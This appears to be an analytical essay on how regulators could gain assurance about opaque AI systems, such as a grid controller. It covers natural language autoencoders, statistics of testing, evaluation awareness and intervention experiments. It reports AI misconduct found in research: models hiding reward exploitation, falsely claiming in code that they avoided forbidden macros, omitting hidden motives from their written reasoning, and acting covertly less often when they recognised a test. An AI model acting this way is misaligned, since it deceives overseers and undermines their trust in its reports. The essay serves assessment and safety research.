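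In several cases the descriptions helped researchers explain a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian well before anything in the question pointed to it, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated reply, then searched for such examples and found them. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result. A separate method that traces influences inside the network supported this interpretation.

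The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervening on the model's activations. When given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then finished the couplet with the new rhyme. It also sometimes wrote odd lines, so the edit did not fully replace the old plan with a new one.

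The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check the statements about the text the model was reading, and found that the verbaliser often named a person or quoted a phrase that was not in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred over several words of the text were more often true. The rate of false statements did not fall during training. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any important finding another way.

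#### Why the descriptions are in English at all

The reward does not require the verbaliser to write readable text. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of the text, and later penalised it for straying far from that style. They then tested whether the descriptions contained hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

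This is reassuring about the information the descriptions contain, but an assessor who suspects an unshared concept would worry more about what they leave out. The pressure to write readable English also pushes the verbaliser to describe everything in human concepts. If the grid controller were a language model, the verbaliser might call its quantity "strain on the network" because that was the nearest phrase. An FVE of 0.7 would leave 30% of the variation unexplained, and the score can't show whether that 30% is noise or what distinguishes the quantity from strain.

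#### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the reconstruction test itself, because a description can be good enough to reconstruct the activations and still be wrong about what they do. They imagine a description that says the activations respond to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry", in which case deleting the part about softening bad news would not make the reconstruction worse. A false account of the activations' purpose would not lower the score either, as long as its wording did not push the reconstructed activations away from the real ones.

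Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had deleted individual statements from their descriptions. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, which seems to answer the objection, but removing false statements on a related subject also did more harm than removing false statements on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how closely related the subject is, which usually goes with truth but is not the same thing. The test also covered only statements about the text, not statements about the model's reasoning.

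In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give experimental evidence that reconstruction can improve without the descriptions becoming more useful. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and tested whether the descriptions revealed things an auditor might want to know. Every score rose early in training. Later, the descriptions became worse at revealing which mathematical technique the model had used and what period a passage came from, while the reconstructions kept improving.

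They also found that Qwen was usually better at judging a writer's native language, or the period of a book, from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This is encouraging for translation, because the descriptions had brought out information that the model contained but did not reliably report. An extra reward for true statements made the descriptions more accurate when the researchers applied it at the end of training. When they applied it throughout, the descriptions became vague, which made them hard to get wrong but would not help an assessor much.

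### Reasoning that the system writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Šekrst and Geld review experiments from 2023 to 2025 that count against reading this text as a translation the system has made for an assessor. When researchers cut the written reasoning short or put mistakes in it, models often gave the same answer, so in those cases the answer did not depend on the written steps. When researchers hid a hint in the question, models followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning.

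Newer models leave things out too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 background instructions that included a formula rewarding even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although without the formula it always gave an odd one. This is strong evidence of an omission because it does not depend on anyone's reading of the activations. They also discuss an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which was told to complete a task without macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but nothing the model wrote did. The evidence of a motive in this case rests on the descriptions, so it is open to the objection that they identify a state without explaining it.

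An assessor should be just as careful when a model does write down a belief, as with Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. A model could also learn to write whatever its readers find convincing, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

Even an honest account would have to use words that people know. If the model based a decision on a concept humans do not share, it could at best describe the nearest human equivalent, and readers may be unable to tell that approximation from a full explanation.

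Public descriptions of these tools may make the mistake more likely. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read such claims would treat a description as testimony and the absence of anything alarming as proof of innocence. The second error seems more serious for a safety case, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that whether a hidden motive appears in the descriptions can depend on the choice of layer.

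### Predicting what the system will do

A translation might pass every check people think of and still leave out something important. The usual reply is that a good translation should predict what the system does in cases nobody has looked at. If it leaves out something important, some of those predictions should fail.

Intervention is one way to make such predictions. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas, and correctly predicted that replacing it with one for California would change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the feature had represented "a place with oil wells", they would have had no reason to expect that answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to phrases. The method ranks candidate phrases by how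 well they match a model's activations, and the researchers swap in different activations to see whether the ranking changes as it should.

Suppose an engineer proposes that the grid controller's quantity measures how close the network is to splitting into disconnected parts. Two groups of engineers receive the sensor records for 200 afternoons they have not seen, and each predicts whether the controller opened a certain switch. Only one group has the translation. If both groups get 150 right, the translation has added nothing, however sensible it sounds. If the group with the translation gets 180 right and the other gets 150, the translation has captured something about the controller. The predictions can be checked against the controller's decisions without knowing what the quantity really represents, whereas the vault's owners had nothing to check against in the case that worried them.

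The group without the translation is essential, because people can often predict a system's behaviour from its inputs alone. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test by Karvonen and colleagues of whether several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, help predict if editing a prompt will change the model's behaviour. None of them improved on predictions from the transcript alone. In their own experiment, Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong answer in a quiz as if it were correct, and used NLA descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Neither their improvements to the NLA nor training beyond the early stage made these judgements better. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If that is generally true, it is a problem for assurance, because regulators need to know what a system would do in different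 conditions.

The 200 afternoons might also miss the cases that matter. If the translation fails only in ice storms, and these occur on one afternoon in 500, a random sample of 200 has about a 67% chance of containing none. Engineers can do better by running the controller on simulated weather and having a computer search for conditions in which its decisions differ most from the translation's predictions. They could use each disagreement either to improve the translation or to identify where it stops working, and the regulator could limit the licence to the conditions where it works. The search cannot cover conditions that the simulation leaves out, and some of those may be relevant to the quantity in ways nobody suspects.

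A translation should also help an assessor find faults, as knowing about heat helped the assessor of the brakes. To test this, a company could plant a fault in a copy of the system and ask investigators to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained it on documents about a made-up Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. The model then learned to exploit the flaws, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator with NLA descriptions could trace the odd behaviour to its cause without seeing the training data. Investigators given sparse autoencoders instead did no better than those without them.

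This is among the best evidence that such translations are useful, because the researchers knew the right answer and the investigator did not. But the planted motive was easy to put into English, since the model had learned it from English documents. The result therefore shows that translation can uncover a hidden human concept, but it doesn't show that translation can convey a concept humans don't share. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

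Successful predictions would provide much of the assurance needed for the grid controller, because people already agree on what they want it to do. If the regulator could predict its decisions in every condition it was likely to meet, she could check whether those decisions would keep the supply on, and it would hardly matter if the translation left out part of the quantity.

With System B, a small gap in the translation could matter a lot. Suppose officials translate effect E as "how far neighbours trust each other", and this predicts the system's choice between two packages 95 times in 100. The other five might be cases where effect E rises because neighbours have become afraid to disagree. The officials would see that their predictions had failed, but they might attribute the failures to noise, since they have no concept that groups those five cases together. Even if they improved the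 translation until it never failed, they would know which packages the system preferred, but not necessarily whether they should prefer them too.

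## Evidence from behaviour, track record and development

If nobody has translated the grid controller's quantity by October, the regulator could leave the quantity unexplained and judge the controller by what it does. The company would welcome this, because it has two years of good performance to show her. It could also give her new test results and the records of how its engineers trained the controller. These are all *substitute evidence*, evidence that an assessor can use without understanding the system's concepts.

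### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know every part of it that is relevant to whether she should believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know all those parts. Large simulations are essentially opaque to everyone because they do more calculations than any person or group could check.

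This kind of opacity comes from the number and speed of the steps. In an earlier book, Humphreys wrote that a computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down enough for a human to examine each step. That is plausible for a weather simulation, whose programmers chose equations about wind and pressure, but slowing down the grid controller would reveal only multiplications. Humphreys briefly addresses this harder case in a footnote, where he treats the question of how far humans could understand "alien categories" as a version of the same challenge.

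*Reliabilism* offers a way to trust an opaque process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliably the process that produced it leads to truth. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup is likely to be good too, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works. A lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't make another good one likely.

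On the simplest version of this view, the regulator's belief that the controller is safe would be justified as long as the controller was in fact reliable, even if she had no way of telling. That is no help to someone who has to decide on a licence. As *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* points out, people who are responsible for a computer system cannot simply assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, therefore propose *computational reliabilism*, which also asks for reasons to think that the process is reliable. They suggest four sources of such reasons:

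- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers check whether differently built models agree. In one comparison, a simulation of an epidemic among individual Italians and another that used regions linked by travel agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second infected 5–10% more of the population.
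- *A history of successes and failures* with the techniques that went into the program.
- *Expert knowledge*, for example about the range in which a result ought to fall.

Engineers can verify little about the grid controller, because nobody wrote down a model for the network to solve. No expert can say whether a value of the quantity looks right, either. Engineers can still validate the controller by measuring whether the supply stayed on. The company could also train several controllers of different designs and check whether they choose the same switches, though controllers that learned from the same records might make the same mistakes.

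Each source of reliability itself needs support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends. In ordinary science it usually reaches someone who understands the method, such as the statistician the regulator could trust. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI systems strain this picture of knowledge as a network of trust between people. Nobody in the regulator's network understands the quantity, so she has to rely on people who know only how well the controller has performed.

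#### When one error is enough

Humphreys later objected to judging a system by its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates his objection with a forensic program that recognises faces. After many correct identifications, the program places an innocent person at a crime scene. This one error hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys thinks it could be bad enough for experts to stop calling the program reliable. He calls such cases *statistically insignificant but serious errors*. A citywide blackout would be one, even if the controller had made a million good decisions first.

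Durán replies that these errors occur when an indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Reliabilists can then set conditions for suspending or revising their trust, instead of waiting for the success rate to fall. This is sensible, but an assessor has to know before the disaster which indicator is missing.

Durán's own example, the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, shows what makes that possible. The rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software failed when converting a value for the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large because Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4. Engineers could have foreseen this by comparing the new flight path with that limit, because they knew the number stood for a velocity. The engineers at the power company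 can look up the highest value their quantity reached in the trials, but they have no such way to work out how a new transmission line would affect it.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

People who think that results can matter more than explanations often cite medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients who refused these drugs until someone explained how they worked would have suffered unnecessarily.

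Relying on plausible explanations has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers had reason to hope that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial of the supplements early because the people taking them were getting more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the other participants. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development are never approved, though most had a plausible theory behind them. Someone who chooses a less accurate AI system because they like its explanation could likewise be relying on a theory that is plausible but false.

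This is a strong argument against always requiring an explanation. Whether it supports licensing the grid controller depends on how closely a trial of the controller resembles a drug trial.

A good aspirin trial from 1990 is still evidence about a tablet bought today, because the molecule is the same and human bodies change very slowly. If the company retrains the grid controller each spring, however, the old trials tested a different model. The regulator could require the company to freeze one version, but the grid would still change as people built wind farms and bought electric cars.

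Drug trials also have a comparison group. Chance decides who gets the drug, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The controller's two good years might have been easy years, in which human operators would have done just as well. To find out, the company could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the controller or the operators would run the grid that day. After a year or two, this would show which of them wasted less power, but not which was more likely to black out a city, because a blackout might happen only once in decades under either.

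Past records are a poor replacement for such a trial. One system that learned from hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. They had died less often in the records because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rating to send them home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk. A defender of opaque systems can fairly reply that the system accurately predicted deaths under the care patients were already getting, and that hospitals should use it only for decisions on which somebody has tested it. By the same rule, the regulator could license the controller for the tasks in its trials if she could tell when a task had changed.

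Harm from a drug usually appears one patient at a time. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one in 10,000, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval and can withdraw one when reports come in. A failure of the grid controller, by contrast, could affect everyone on the grid at once. If a company installed the same network on twenty grids, it might fail on all of them in the same cold week.

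Finally, an aspirin tablet does not act differently because somebody is testing it. Some AI systems do.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose that each trial of a system has the same chance *p* of failure, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* could reasonably be after a clean record, statisticians look for the value at which so good a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

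(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Suppose that in two years the controller made a million switching decisions and came through eight bad storms without a failure. Counting decisions gives an upper bound of three failures in a million. But if a fault would affect every decision during a storm, those decisions are not independent, and the engineers should count storms. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of failure in 31% of storms. The insulin pump's trial has the same weakness, with millions of doses but only 600 patients.

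Much lower failure rates seem impossible to confirm by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that engineers testing one copy should expect to wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With ten copies the wait would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years. A precise estimate would take even longer, because an estimate based on one failure would be very rough.

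Engineers could also fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement, but this would take too long. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from six programs. In one, removing bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1% by the sixth bug. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

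Language models may be worse candidates for this method. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that training cannot remove all of a model's harmful outputs because the model has a huge number of rare defects. Suppose a model has 100,000 defects, each triggered by one input in 100 million. Together they make it fail on one input in 1,000. A million tests would uncover about 1,000 of the defects. If the developer repaired all of those without introducing new ones, the model would still have 99% of its defects and nearly the same failure rate.

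Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. They thought this exception had little relevance to aircraft controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. They also assumed that engineers could seldom afford more than ten copies of a system, whereas a company can now run thousands of copies of a neural network. For a modern AI system, three million trials may be affordable. But somebody still has to decide whether each result was correct, and the test inputs have to resemble the ones the system will meet in use.

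#### What engineers knew before they started

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli by asking what a clean record says about the future. If an assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after *n* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

*n* / (*n* + *t*)

When *t* equals *n*, the chance is one half, so two good years gave the regulator only an even chance of two more. To be 99% confident of one more good winter, she would need to have seen 99 already.

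*Conservative Bayesian* methods let engineers take account of what they knew beforehand. Suppose they believe with probability θ that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have some, it fails with an unknown chance *x* on each trial. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next one fails is

(1 − θ) × *x*(1 − *x*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *x*)ⁿ]

The engineers can avoid guessing *x* by using the value that gives the highest chance of failure on the next trial. This value is near 1/*n*, because a much larger *x* would probably have caused a failure in the tests and a much smaller one would be less dangerous. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that chance is at most about 1 in 53,000 if θ = 0.95, and about 1 in 3,600 if θ = 0.5.

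The confidence θ that a system has no dangerous faults has to come from a source other than the trials. For a brake or a reactor shutdown system, it comes largely from people who understand the design and have looked for ways it could go wrong. For a large neural network, it is hard to see how engineers could justify a θ of 95%, and an unexplained quantity that affects the network's decisions is a reason to choose a lower figure.

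### Which situations the system treats as alike

Machine learning developers hope that a system that works on its training examples will also work on all similar cases. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this as only a hope, because nobody can analyse the network and testing covers a small fraction of the possible cases. A concept that humans do not share makes the problem worse, because cases that look alike to the assessor may be quite different to the system, as with the patients in the insulin pump's trial.

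Suppose the controller fails on 10% of afternoons when its quantity is high, and never otherwise. In testing, the quantity is high on one afternoon in 1,000. A run of 3,000 test afternoons would include about three of these, and the controller would have about a 74% chance of passing the test. If it passed, the regulator would calculate an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 afternoons. Then the company replaces some old transformers with new ones that every power engineer considers equivalent. The quantity is now high on one afternoon in five, so the controller fails on 2% of afternoons, twenty times the bound. The regulator calculated the bound correctly, but it applied only to the mix of afternoons in the test.

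Random sampling can solve part of this problem. If the company could draw its test afternoons at random from the ones on which it will use the controller, the sample would tend to contain every kind of afternoon in the right proportion, including kinds that only the controller distinguishes. Nobody would need to know what the quantity meant, which is an advantage of behavioural evidence over explanation. But the company can only sample from the past or from a simulation, and must then argue that next winter will be similar in the ways that matter. It needs the missing concept to make that argument. Even without the concept, engineers could measure the quantity and raise an alarm if it became unusually high.

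The difficulty also affects reliabilism. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* considers an AI system that is reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs. Whether a user is justified in believing its output depends on the range one chooses. An assessor can often describe the safe range for a familiar machine. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, discuss an emergency brake for "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". The regulator could likewise license the controller for temperatures above −5°C, but if the true limit of its competence depends on the quantity, some of the dangerous conditions could occur above that temperature.

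### When an AI system passes an exam

The bar exam covers only a tiny fraction of the questions a client might bring. It is still useful because people who can answer its questions can usually do related things it does not test, such as noticing that a client has described two different contracts. Examiners can leave those skills untested because they know a good deal about how skills go together in people.

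The same pass by an AI system is weaker evidence of what else it can do. The system may have seen very similar questions in training, or found the answers by a method that works on exam questions but not on clients' problems. The image classifiers described earlier did well on ordinary photographs but not on imperceptibly altered ones, a weakness that an optician would not think to test for in a human. If a system also relies on concepts that its examiners lack, they know even less about which other skills to expect from its score.

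Character is harder to examine than skill. People judge honesty partly from signs that are difficult to fake, such as nervousness, and a lawyer's past conduct is some evidence of how she will treat clients. Companies train AI systems on human writing and on what people approve of, so a system may appear trustworthy because its training rewarded the signs of trustworthiness. A calm, candid manner is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness in an AI system than in a person.

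An AI system is in some ways easier to examine than a person. It can take 10,000 exams in a week, and an exact copy can take the same exam under slightly different conditions. Researchers can also test many systems and measure which exam scores predict good performance at work. Their results would gradually replace assumptions about human minds with evidence about machines. But that evidence would come from existing systems, and the same scores might not predict the performance of a new system trained differently.

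### Systems that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It matters because the arithmetic above holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations covering more than 180 settings, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

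The real improvement may be smaller than these figures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered how much of the reasoning expressed this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they seemed aware of a test and more if they did not. Some of the fall in covert actions may therefore come from better recognition of tests rather than better conduct. The experiment shows that awareness of a test can change the behaviour an assessor is trying to measure. It does not show how often either model would act covertly in ordinary use, and both models are now old.

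A larger test would not correct this. Suppose a system acts covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, assessors will see covert actions in 1% of them and may become suspicious. If it recognises 99.9%, they will see covert actions in 0.01%, and there is about a 97% chance that a run of 300 tests will show none. The assessors would then report an upper bound of 1%, although the true rate in use was 10%. Better recognition of tests therefore improves the test record even if the system's conduct in use stays the same.

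An assessor can make tests more realistic, but she can remove only the clues she thinks of. Simulated sensor readings might differ from real ones in some statistical pattern that no engineer has noticed. This can matter even if the system is not deceptive. If the grid controller's quantity takes different values on simulated data, the controller's behaviour in the simulator will be a poor guide to its behaviour on the grid.

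Systems can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real organisations. Teaching a system that most strange situations are tests could therefore make it less careful in real ones. Assessors can reduce both problems by observing the system in actual use, with close supervision and limited powers, because the evidence then comes from the setting they care about. The records will still contain few emergencies, and a system that could recognise supervision might behave differently without it.

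### Evidence from how engineers built the system

Regulators approve aircraft software partly because engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do that with a neural network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with *learning assurance*, which applies much of the usual scrutiny to the data and training instead.

Under this approach, developers first state the conditions in which the system will operate, known as its *operational design domain*. They set requirements for the data and show that the data cover those conditions completely and in suitable proportions. They keep the final test data separate from the training data, record how they chose and trained the network, and check the trained network against its requirements. Finally, they check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

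These steps can expose serious faults without anyone interpreting the network. If the grid controller's training records contain no ice storms, the regulator has good reason to doubt how it will perform in one. If some test afternoons were also in the training data, she should discount the test score. Records can also help explain a fault after someone notices it. When Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian, Anthropic's researchers confirmed their guess about the cause by finding mismatched examples in its training data, which they could do only because someone had kept the data.

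Good development records are weaker evidence that a network is safe when it relies on concepts its developer lacks. The developer of a grid controller can check that his data cover the right range of temperatures, loads and wind speeds, but not the right range of a quantity he has no concept of. The network had not yet learned that quantity when he began collecting data. After training, he could measure it across the data and look for gaps, but he would not know which values to expect on the grid next winter.

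The result of training also depends a lot on chance. Altered photographs that fooled one image classifier often failed to fool others trained the same way from different random starting weights. The training records of those classifiers could be identical except for the starting weights, and an assessor could not have used them to work out which classifier had which weakness. Evidence about a training process therefore supports a claim about the networks it tends to produce, and an assessor needs a further argument to apply that claim to a particular network.

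A company could measure this variation by repeating the training. If it trained 20 controllers from different starting points and none failed a demanding set of tests, the same formula as before would give 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of controllers from that process would fail them. The regulator would learn something about the next controller from the same process, but the controller the company wants to install is better judged by its own test results. Neither kind of evidence would reveal a weakness that all 20 shared and the tests did not cover.

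## Evidence from internal structures that cannot be named

Besides watching the controller and keeping records of its training, the power company's engineers can measure the quantity at any time and change it by hand, even though they do not know what it means. They could use such experiments to find out how strongly a structure affects the controller's decisions. They might also find out whether the controller reached today's decision in the same way as earlier decisions that turned out well.

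### Experiments on a structure without a name

Pierucci and colleagues propose a procedure for studying a structure that has a designation but no interpretation, though they report no experiments with it. For the grid controller, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. The engineers look for a pattern of activations that recurs on many different afternoons, and write down exactly how to find it again.
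2. They raise or lower it while the controller is running, and record some outcome, such as whether the controller changes its decision about switch 12.
3. On the same afternoons, they make an equally large change in a random direction. Any large disturbance may upset a network, so the structure matters only if changing it does more than this.
4. They fix the whole procedure and repeat it on afternoons that played no part in the search.
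5. They compare how well two hypotheses predict the new results. Under H₀, changing the structure does no more than a random disturbance would. Under H₁, it has an effect of its own.

The comparison produces a number called the Bayes factor:

BF = P(results | H₁) / P(results | H₀)

Suppose random disturbances change the controller's decision on 10% of afternoons. The engineers alter the quantity on 20 new afternoons, and the decision changes on eight of them. The chance of exactly eight changes under H₀ is about 0.00036. Calculating the chance under H₁ also requires an assumption about the rate of change, so suppose the engineers specified beforehand that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely under H₁. Every count from 0 to 20 is then equally likely, so the chance of eight is 1/21, or about 0.048. The Bayes factor is about 134, which strongly favours H₁. If the decision had changed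 on only two afternoons, the factor would have been about 0.17, which favours H₀ by six to one.

The engineers need fresh afternoons because a network contains so many structures. If they tried 1,000 structures with no special effect, there would be about a 34% chance that at least one would still change the decision on eight or more of 20 afternoons.

They also need a sensible way to switch a structure off. Pierucci and colleagues warn against assuming that a value of zero means the structure is absent. If the quantity normally lies between 40 and 60, setting it to zero puts the controller in a state that never occurs in normal operation, and its reaction may have little bearing on how it usually behaves. Replacing the quantity with its value from a comparable afternoon would be a fairer test.

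Engineers can measure a structure's effect even if the effect makes no sense to anyone. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a structure that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to contain the letter "a". Engineers could count such words without knowing what purpose the pattern serves in the model. They could also record which other structures this one resembles, and whether two structures combine by some fixed rule to give a third. Similarly, nineteenth-century chemists knew the proportions in which elements combine long before anyone discovered the electrons that explain them.

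#### Features that track something and do nothing

There is good reason to run the intervention even when a structure already seems to make sense, as Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained very small transformers on artificial languages whose rules they had written, so they knew what the networks had to keep track of. One language consisted of arithmetic with the operation written first, so "plus 4 9" is complete, while "plus 4" needs one more number.

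The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to break the networks' activations into components. In the arithmetic network, one component was active exactly when the expression needed one more part. It looked like a counter, and the network had to count somehow, because more than 99% of its output followed the rules. But when the researchers forced the component to its highest value, to zero, or to the negative of its highest value, the network still finished their sample expressions with the right number of parts. In another network, trained on simple English sentences, one component was active only on adjectives. Changing it had essentially no visible effect on the kinds of words the network produced.

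These networks and languages were much simpler than real ones, so the result does not show how often this happens in large models. The researchers had some preliminary success fixing the problem by training the autoencoder to prefer components that affect the output. Still, an assessor should be suspicious of a feature supported only by a convincing label. If the company's alarm monitored such a component, the controller could go badly wrong while the reading stayed normal.

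A failed intervention is not conclusive either. A network may hold the same information in two places, so changing one has no effect if the network can rely on the other.

If the company carried out the whole procedure, its safety case could claim that changing quantity 7 by a stated amount, in stated conditions, alters a measured share of switching decisions. This would justify monitoring the quantity and perhaps handing control to the operators when it leaves the range seen in the trials. It would not show that any value of the quantity is safe. The engineers would still have to try the altered decisions on a simulator or a real grid to find out whether they were better or worse.

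### Heuristic explanations

The regulator also wants to know how likely a major blackout is, but if blackouts are rare enough, testing can't show her. The Alignment Research Center, the group behind the vault example, hopes to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this work as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system. The explanations would be mathematical, and a computer could use them even if no person understood them as a whole.

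Mathematicians already use arguments that fall short of proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about prime numbers. If *N* is one billion, about one in a billion whole numbers near *e*^*N* is prime. The range from *e*^*N* to *e*^*N* + 1,000*N* contains a trillion whole numbers, so it should contain about 1,000 primes. Fewer than 500 or more than 2,000 would be astonishing, but proving that the count lies between those bounds might take more computing than anyone could ever do.

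A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that takes any mathematical quantity *Y* and an argument π of this kind, and returns its best estimate of *Y* given π, written G(*Y* | π). Nobody has built a general one. Christiano and colleagues illustrate how it should behave using the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Without any arguments, the program should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which gives an estimate of 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the first digit is 5, it should change the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once it has a proof for each of the 20 digits, it should return the exact answer, 78.

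An estimator's answer can change whenever it receives a new argument, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, and nobody has to reconsider a correct proof later. Unlike the explanations people give each other, the estimator's arguments could refer to thousands of activations that have no names.

The estimator should treat two parts of a calculation as independent until an argument connects them. This is worrying because, in the brake example, an estimator given only the figures for leaks would multiply them, as the engineers did. If it were also given the argument about the hot exhaust, it would raise its estimate. A defeater in this scheme is therefore an argument that changes the estimate, but somebody still has to find it. The researchers hope to automate the search, according to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of the work.

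It is also unclear exactly what makes an estimator a good one. Christiano and colleagues argue that it should not be able to predict its own errors, or in symbols:

G(*Y* − G(*Y* | π) | π) = 0

If the program can predict that its estimate is too low, it should already have raised it. One way to make this precise would be to require that the errors average zero across a range of problems. The Alignment Research Center rejected that version, and its *Research update* leaves open what should replace it.

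#### Scoring an explanation in bits

*Surprise accounting* is the Center's method for comparing explanations. An explanation's score is the number of bits needed to state it plus the bits of surprise that remain after accounting for it, and a lower score is better. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

An invented circuit has six on-off switches, and so 64 possible settings. The switches feed a network of ten gates, each with two input wires. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both inputs are true, an OR gate when at least one is, and any wire may carry a NOT, which reverses the signal. The network produces a signal *P*, which travels along two wires to an eleventh and final gate. The circuit's output is TRUE for all 64 settings, and we want to know why.

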